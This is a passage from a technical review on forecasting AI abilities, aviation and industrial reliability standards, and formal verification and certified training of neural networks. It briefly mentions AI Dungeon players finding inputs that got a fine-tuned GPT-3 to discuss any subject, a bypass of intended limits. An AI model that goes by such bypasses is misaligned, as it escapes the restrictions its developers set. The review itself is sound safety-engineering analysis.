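Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. They consider it an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in how the model works.

### How often do task forecasts work?

Developers often forecast a task in two steps, first from size and data to loss, and then from loss to performance on the task. A common formula for the second step is

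y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is performance on the task and x is the loss on a separate set of text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how well this kind of formula fitted 46 tasks from an earlier study. It fitted closely for 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, or rose and then fell, or was very noisy, or showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

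Small changes in method also affected the results. On a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training sets looked better. A common-sense test showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

The 39% figure comes from a single set of models, so it isn't a general success rate. Some failures also result from how the trends were measured. For example, one task showed no trend in a study whose models all had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, reports that better scoring methods reduce the irregularity without removing it. More encouragingly, it also reports that models with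 the same loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or design, as long as their training data are the same. Developers who change the data for a new model therefore can't rely on this similarity.

### Predicting success on a single question

People can also try to forecast which questions an existing model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, do this by rating what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

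One of the scales, volume, covers the problem of the ten-token answer. The preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but doesn't require better reasoning.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half of the time. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with a typical demand of 2, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demands of about 4 or 5.

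The researchers trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly, using the ratings and the model's past results. People can interpret the ratings, though not the forest that combines them. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A forecast that used only the model's average accuracy would have an AUC of 0.5. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

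These forecasts therefore work well for a large batch of questions but much less well for a single question. With an AUC of 0.75, the forest, given one success and one failure, ranks the failure higher a quarter of the time. Agents' own stated confidence scored between 0.54 and 0.75 in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but the tasks differ too much to compare those scores fairly with the forest's.

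On familiar tasks, more capable models were mostly easier to predict. The AUC was 0.77 for Davinci-002, which got 16% of the questions right, and 0.88 for GPT-4o, which got 71% right. But it was only 0.85 for o1, which got 84% right. On new benchmarks, the AUC fell more for reasoning models (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for others (by 0.01 to 0.06). Part of the reason may be that the benchmarks contain few questions that the best models reliably get wrong.

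Researchers have begun to extend this work to agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) assembles results for 5,230 tasks and 497 agents to estimate a task's difficulty from its description before any agent attempts it. The data average only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, so they are of little use for measuring consistency. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) finds that a coding agent's ability is roughly the sum of one number for the language model and another for the software around it. This should help forecast how well a new combination of familiar models and software will perform. For an entirely new benchmark, the method gives only a coarse estimate of each task's difficulty.

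### What can be known before training

All these methods need results from a finished model. To use them earlier, a developer would have to forecast the new model's abilities on each scale. Zhou and colleagues found that abilities rise with the number of parameters within a family of models, with diminishing returns, but they fitted their curves to models that already existed.

A developer can forecast a network's average loss before training it if the data and methods stay much the same and the increase in computing power isn't too great. Developers can also forecast performance on a particular task when smaller models already show steady, measurable progress on it. If the smaller models all still perform no better than chance, nobody can reliably say how large a model must be to succeed, or whether size alone will be enough.

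Forecasts of this kind also need a test, and people write tests only for abilities they have thought of. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game whose developers had trained GPT-3 further for role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss any subject.

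## What do reliability standards require, and can testing show it?

People who cannot list every way a system might fail can still try to show that it fails rarely enough. Engineers in aviation and the process industries have done this for decades, and their standards give figures for how rare a failure must be.

### Targets in figures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) bases the allowed probability of a failure on how much harm it would do.

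| Kind of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

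According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once per billion hours. Even at that rate, a given failure has about a 10% chance of happening at least once among 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

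The FAA treats these figures as guidelines, and a design that meets them may still not be safe enough. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a system in more frequent or continuous use, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

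| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs, which make industrial electronics, publish ranges for both kinds of use. Mixing up the ranges is a serious mistake. A SIL 4 shutdown system may fail up to once in 10,000 demands, but if that limit were read as once in 10,000 hours, it would allow a failure about every 14 months.

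The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows how engineers check such a target, using a shutdown system with three pressure sensors, a small computer and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. They calculate from the failure rates of the parts that the system fails 1 time in 777, which puts it in SIL 2. The same formulas give about 1 failure in 100 for a single valve and 1 in 8,000 for a pair that fail independently. But the association assumes that 10% of valve failures affect both valves, so the pair fails about 1 time in 950. The figure for the whole system worsened to 1 in 295 when the association allowed for more shared faults among the sensors and for yearly checks that miss some faults.

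These calculations cover only random hardware failures, whose rates engineers know from experience with similar parts. The computer contributes about 2 failures per million demands, but that figure excludes errors in its program, which could be far more dangerous.

### How much testing is enough?

The direct way to measure how often a program fails is to run it and count the failures. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a perfect record only 5% likely:

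(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a network reads 300 X-rays without an error, we can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate on similar X-rays is below about 1%. For a failure rate per hour, n is the number of hours. A target of one failure per 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies of the system could complete in about four months. A target of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies would still need about 340 years, and a single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. These figures assume that the test conditions match those in service and that somebody notices every failure.

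Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A single system that just met this target would run for over a million years on average before failing. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years on average.

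Butler and Finelli also considered reliability growth models, which use the record of past bug fixes to predict how often the repaired program will fail. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the target. But the 23rd bug would cause so few failures that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs they examined, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

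Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion runs. But shared failures at such low rates would be too rare to observe, so nobody can test whether the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested independence at higher failure rates by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared errors than it would predict. Separately trained networks may have the same problem, since an input designed to make one network err often makes others err too.

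Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people believed beforehand. Suppose somebody starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a 0.1% chance of another million. Strong prior evidence can raise these figures, but it is hard to get. For example, if all ten systems built with a development method have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. This is far below what a one-in-a-billion target requires.

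Faster computers have relaxed some of these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that developers can now simulate very long tests. The results are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the answers, so these become the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all systems, because the available evidence varies between systems.

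### What driverless fleets can show

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the formula above, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take billions of miles, because telling two similar rates apart requires data on many deaths.

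This target is much easier to meet than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, human driving results in about 270 deaths per billion hours.

Driverless taxis have since produced some of the data that Kalra and Paddock wanted. Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), compared the company's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

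That distance is long enough to measure events that human drivers experience once every few million miles. Suppose human drivers would have had 10 serious crashes over that distance and the driverless cars had two. If the cars were only as safe as people, the chance of their having two or fewer would be about 0.3%.

Deaths are too rare to compare in this way. At the human rate, we would expect about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the fleet's rate was below 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human average. At 25 miles an hour, that bound would be about 1,300 times the hourly aviation limit for a catastrophic failure.

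The figures also combine results from successive versions of the software, so they aren't a test of any one version. They apply only to the places where the cars drove. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

### What software assurance adds to testing

Aircraft manufacturers use development assurance, a controlled process for preventing and finding errors, instead of testing their software for billions of hours. The FAA allows this because it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. The process is stricter where a failure would do more harm. DO-178, the main set of guidelines for software, has level A for software that could cause a catastrophic failure, B for a hazardous one, C for a major one and D for a minor one.

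Suppose that an aircraft must warn its pilots when it is below 500 feet with the landing gear up. In simplified form, the process has four parts:

1. Engineers write this down as a requirement and divide it into more detailed ones, for example about how to measure height.
2. Programmers write code for each detailed requirement and record which lines implement it. This is traceability, and it works in both directions: every requirement should lead to some code, and every piece of code should lead back to a requirement.
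3. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. With the gear up at 400 feet the warning should sound, and it should stop if either the gear goes down or the aircraft climbs to 600 feet.
4. Reviewers check the requirements, the code and the tests.

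Suppose a programmer has added a line that turns off the warning at one unusual flap setting. Thousands of hours of simulated flight might never include that setting with the gear up. But the coverage results would show that no test had executed the line, the trace records would show that no requirement called for it, and a reviewer could ask why it was there. Assurance can therefore reveal errors that random testing would probably miss.

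But this approach doesn't produce a failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini criticized regulators for demanding a very low probability of failure, which nobody can prove a system achieves, and then accepting other evidence that is not sufficient. They also complained that there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. In their view, these practices give us reason to believe that a program may have no faults, but they don't show that it fails at a particular low rate.

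According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why learned weights break the chain

The problem for neural networks starts with the requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, describes how neural networks affect each part of the process. Engineers can require a network to find 99% of runways in a set of images, but they can't state in terms of pixels what makes something a runway. If they could, they might not need a network. The training examples have to supply that detail, and it can be wrong, as it was with the X-rays in the pneumonia study.

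Neural networks also fail to meet the traceability requirement. Engineers can trace and test the code that runs a network as usual, since it is ordinary software that multiplies and adds numbers. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, and none of the pneumonia network's weights comes directly from a requirement the way the number 500 does in the landing-gear program.

Structural coverage can still be calculated for a neural network, but it is no longer informative. A conventional program executes different lines for different inputs, so a line that never runs points to a missing test or an unexplained function. A typical network carries out the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage, even if that test contains no runway.

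Reviewers cannot fill the gap by reading the weights, because researchers could not reliably describe most of them even in a sparse model built to be readable. Repairs are also harder to check. A programmer can delete the line about flaps and retest whatever depends on it, but retraining can change weights throughout a network, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

A network with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same input every time, so randomness is not the main obstacle. Engineers do have to check that this remains true when they move the network from training computers to the smaller ones on an aircraft, which may round numbers differently. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, nonetheless describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree and say that a trained model responds consistently to similar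 inputs, which is too strong given what we know about adversarial examples.

### What aviation accepts instead

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* lists the reasons engineers can't reliably apply existing aviation standards to AI. Regulators have since begun to develop substitutes for the parts of those standards that don't work for AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute learning assurance. It moves much of the scrutiny from the finished program to the data and the training process. Developers must define the conditions in which the network will operate, and show that their data cover those conditions and are correctly labeled. They must also keep records linking each version of the network to the data and training run that produced it. They then test the network on independent data, check its response to small disturbances,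 and show that it still works properly on the aircraft's hardware.

EASA also asks for quantified limits on how much worse the network might do on new cases. A simple limit of this kind follows from a standard result in statistics. If a network makes errors on a share e of n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most

e + √(3/(2n))

With 100,000 test cases, the second term is about 0.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that a network is 99% accurate, but far too imprecise for a target of one in a billion. The bound also holds only if new cases come from the same source as the test cases, which was not true of the pneumonia network's patients in Indiana.

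EASA still asks for some explanation, enough for engineers to investigate errors and for pilots to use the output sensibly. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects developers to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as extra safeguards around the network.

For now, EASA intends to accept only networks that are trained on labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. It excludes software at levels A and B. Developers can apply under special conditions based on its guidance papers. In November 2025, EASA opened a public consultation on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

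The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. One of the first was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, a task that would otherwise require a much slower calculation. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network's function was classified as level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

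Both regulators are also waiting for a common standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers only non-adaptive networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. Under its performance-based approach, engineers decide how well the network must perform and what errors they can accept, then show that it meets those thresholds. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the working group now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

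The restriction to level C makes statistical sense, whether or not that was the committee's reason. Level C covers major failures, for which the FAA's limit is about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. As calculated above, 100 copies could complete enough failure-free testing to show this in about four months. For hazardous failures, they would need about 34 years. If tests represent real flights, they can therefore make up for much of the missing traceability at level C, but not at levels A and B. At those levels, developers would need something else, such as a mathematical proof about the network or a simpler system that can take over from it.

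### Rules for cars and the EU AI Act

The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which can appear before experts have agreed on a full standard. It adds guidance on AI to the existing standards for faults in a car's electronics and for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. It relies on an assurance argument rather than an explanation of every weight. The manufacturer states why the remaining risk is acceptable and supports this with evidence about the data, the design, the tests and the car's performance on the road, but somebody still has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

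The EU's AI Act is a law and covers many more uses. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against attacks, including adversarial examples. They can achieve robustness partly through backup systems. Article 15 doesn't require developers to explain how a network reaches its answers, although other articles require technical documentation and enough transparency for users to interpret the output.

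These duties do not apply yet. Those for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2027. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Aircraft and cars have their own EU safety laws, so the Act affects them mainly by obliging the EU to take requirements like those in Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

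Article 15 contains no numerical target. What counts as appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the current state of technology, and technical standards will have to specify the details. A stated accuracy also needs a description of the cases used to measure it, or buyers cannot tell whether it applies to their own cases.

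## Can a neural network be formally verified, and at what cost to performance?

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tries. Verification treats the trained network as a mathematical function, so nobody has to understand what the individual weights do.

A verification problem consists of a network f with fixed weights, a set X of inputs, and a property that the outputs must have. The task is to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an x in X for which it doesn't.

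For a picture classifier, X usually contains everything close to one known picture. Suppose the network gives each class a score, the right class is y, and each pixel value may change by up to ε. The property is that y still gets the highest score, which we can express as a margin:

m = min over x in X and i ≠ y of [ f_y(x) − f_i(x) ]

If m is positive, no permitted change alters the answer. Trying every picture is infeasible, because even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture could take only three values, there would be about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures. An attack such as projected gradient descent finds one picture with a low margin, which gives an upper limit on m, but proving that m is positive requires a lower limit.

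A verifier is *sound* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, and one that always answers "proved" is complete but not sound. An engineer can cope with some unknowns by getting evidence elsewhere, but an unsound proof is worse than no proof because the engineer may rely on it.

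*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers could. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the Reluplex verifier as both sound and complete.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The difficulty comes from the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we knew which ReLUs were on (positive input) and which were off, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could find its worst case quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs.

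A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but probably not for every network. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The usual way to show that a problem is this hard is to turn a known hard problem into it. One such problem is 3-SAT, which involves choosing true or false for each of several variables so that every condition in a list holds. An example of a condition is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails, which is when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. With one such neuron for each condition, the sum of their outputs is the number of failed conditions.

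The inputs to a network can also lie between 0 and 1, so each letter needs two more neurons, which compute

ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

This is 0 if a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. We use a verifier to try to prove that no input makes both sums zero. Any counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a proof would show that there is no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

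Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that reachability, a basic verification problem, remains hard even for simple properties of networks with one hidden layer, so the difficulty doesn't depend on depth. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied a step missing from an earlier proof of NP-completeness.

These results concern the worst case. Reluplex searches for a counterexample by adjusting all the neurons' values together. It temporarily lets some neurons break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and considers the on and off cases separately only when the repairs fail. Katz and colleagues found that it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

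### Bounds and branching

Newer verifiers mostly work by bounding a network's outputs. The simplest method, which uses interval bounds, starts with a range for each input, calculates a range for each neuron in the next layer, and continues to the output. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie within r of a centre c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The verifier then applies ReLU to both ends of each range.

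These bounds are sound but often loose. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The true output is always 0. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval bounds on the difference are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The bounds allow one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1 because they don't account for both depending on the same x.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. For x between 0 and 0.5, each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, so the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the bounds on the difference are the same. Halving the input range therefore halves the error, and splitting it into 100 equal pieces would reduce the error to 0.01. But with five inputs, splitting each range into 100 pieces gives 10 billion combinations, and with the 3,072 inputs of a small picture this approach is infeasible.

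Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the difference is x − x = 0 and the bound is exact. The harder case is a range that includes negative numbers, such as −1 to 1. The verifier then encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 and at least −0.5. Interval bounds would again give −1 and 1. Slopes of 0 and 1 are also valid for the lower line, but here they give no improvement over intervals. The best current verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients to search for good slopes.

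If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem by whether a ReLU is on or off. In the example, both ReLUs are off and output 0 when x is negative, and both output x when x is positive, so checking these two cases shows that the difference is exactly 0.

A branch-and-bound verifier calculates bounds for a case and drops the case if they prove the property. It stops if it finds a counterexample; otherwise, it splits the case in two and repeats. For ReLU networks this method is complete in principle, because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. In practice the number of cases can double with each round of splitting, so the verifier may run out of time.

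### A network with a written specification

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. One advisory is "clear of conflict", and the others tell the aircraft to turn.

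Engineers can write requirements for this system because its inputs have physical meanings. One requirement is that the advisory must be "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. The set X is a range of distances, angles and speeds, and the property is that the score for "clear of conflict" is lower than the other four. Another is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. Katz and colleagues proved properties of both kinds, and each proof covers infinitely many situations.

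These networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of network and property. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

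Even a full set of proofs would not show that the aircraft avoids collisions. The properties cover what to do when the intruder is far away or dangerously close, but they omit much of the space in between. They also concern one advisory at a time and assume the sensors are right. During a flight, each turn changes the next input, so engineers have to verify the network together with a model of how the aircraft moves. Some of the tools in the competition can do this for simple systems.

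### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, had 11 teams with 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026, up from 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives results for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
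|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | Similar sentences get the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advisory suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
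| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem for VGG-16 but left more than a third unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel, which probably leaves most ReLUs fixed as either on or off. Transformers use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easy problems.

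Overall, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence filters, so this isn't a success rate for neural networks in general. None of the benchmarks involves a network close to the size of a modern language model.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Simple methods therefore find most of the failures that any tool finds, but proving that there are none usually takes far more work.

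A verifier can give wrong answers even when its method is sound, because the program that implements the method may have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and another tool gave 955, many of them due to a late bug. Benchmarks with known answers, including 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems like the one above, revealed some of these errors.

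A false proof can go unnoticed when nobody knows the correct answer to a verification problem. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems in a benchmark, 77 more than any other tool. ACT may use a better method, but the benchmark's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the program. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run on hardware that rounds, so a result very close to the limit can come out differently. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help with tools like Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. It came second without a recorded error.

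### Training networks that are easier to verify

An ordinary network is usually hard to verify even where it is robust, because the bounds widen at every layer. Certified training therefore makes the bounds part of the training. Compare three versions of the loss on a picture: L_adv, the loss on the worst alteration that an attack finds; L_worst, the loss on the truly worst alteration; and L_ver, the loss calculated from the bounds. They always satisfy

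L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_ver

Adversarial training minimizes the first and certified training the last. If L_ver is low enough, the bounds themselves prove that the answer can't change. Many methods mix the two, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain. One of the best minimizes

α × L_ver + (1 − α) × L_adv

where a higher α puts more weight on proof. Surprisingly, interval bounds currently work best for training, although they are among the loosest.

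This training tends to lower accuracy because it penalizes networks for loose bounds as well as for real weaknesses. In the example above, subtracting one ReLU from the other did no harm, but the interval bounds treated it as a possible error of 1. A real network often compares features that depend on the same pixels, and each comparison widens the bounds. Training can tighten them by shrinking the weights or avoiding the comparison, even if the comparison was useful.

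The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The figures for ordinary and adversarial training come from the RobustBench lists, and those for certified training come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Training | Ordinary pictures (%) | Under attack (%) | Proved robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, 2019 | 84.92 | 53.08 | No proof |
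| Adversarial, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | No proof |
| Certified, 2026 | 57.19 | At least 35.49 | 35.49 |

The certified network's accuracy on ordinary pictures is 36 points lower than that of the best adversarially trained network. Some of this gap is due to the 2024 network's much larger size and its training on millions of generated pictures, rather than to the need for proof. But the 2019 network, which was trained without extra pictures, is still almost 28 points more accurate than the certified one.

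Certified networks also seem to be less robust than adversarially trained ones when attacked. Kaulen and colleagues attacked a certified network that was right on 54.34% of ordinary pictures, and it stayed right on 38.06%. The best adversarially trained network scored far higher, at 73.71%, although the attacks were not the same. A buyer therefore has to choose between a network that classifies about three-quarters of the pictures correctly under every attack tried so far and one that is proven to classify about a third correctly under any attack of this size.

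Certified networks lose much less accuracy when the changes are smaller and the task is easier. With changes of up to 2/255, a certified network gets 83.54% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right and is provably robust on 66.04%. For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1, *CTBENCH* (2024) reports 98.86% accuracy on ordinary pictures and provable robustness on 98.25%.

Progress has also been uneven. According to figures that Kaulen and colleagues collected, a 2021 method reached 66.84% accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy at 2/255. Both have since risen by more than 13 points. At 8/255, the same method reached 48.94% and 34.97%. Ordinary accuracy has since risen by about 8 points, but certified accuracy by only half a point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled.

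These figures may also be too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, the results for CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

The remaining loss of performance is partly due to the verifier. Ladner and colleagues also describe a wider network for changes of 2/255. It is more accurate on ordinary pictures (85.37%), but its certified accuracy is only 60.28%, because the verifier failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of the pictures. If the network is robust on all of those, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, whereas the narrower network's is at most 72.62%. The wider network might therefore be more robust as well as more accurate, even though the verifier can currently prove less about it.

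### Randomized smoothing

Another way to get a guarantee is to change how the network answers. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the network would label a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat". An attacker who alters the picture by an ℓ₂ distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of "cat" can't change abruptly. In the worst case it drops to

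Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. This stays above one half, so "cat" still wins, as long as

d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

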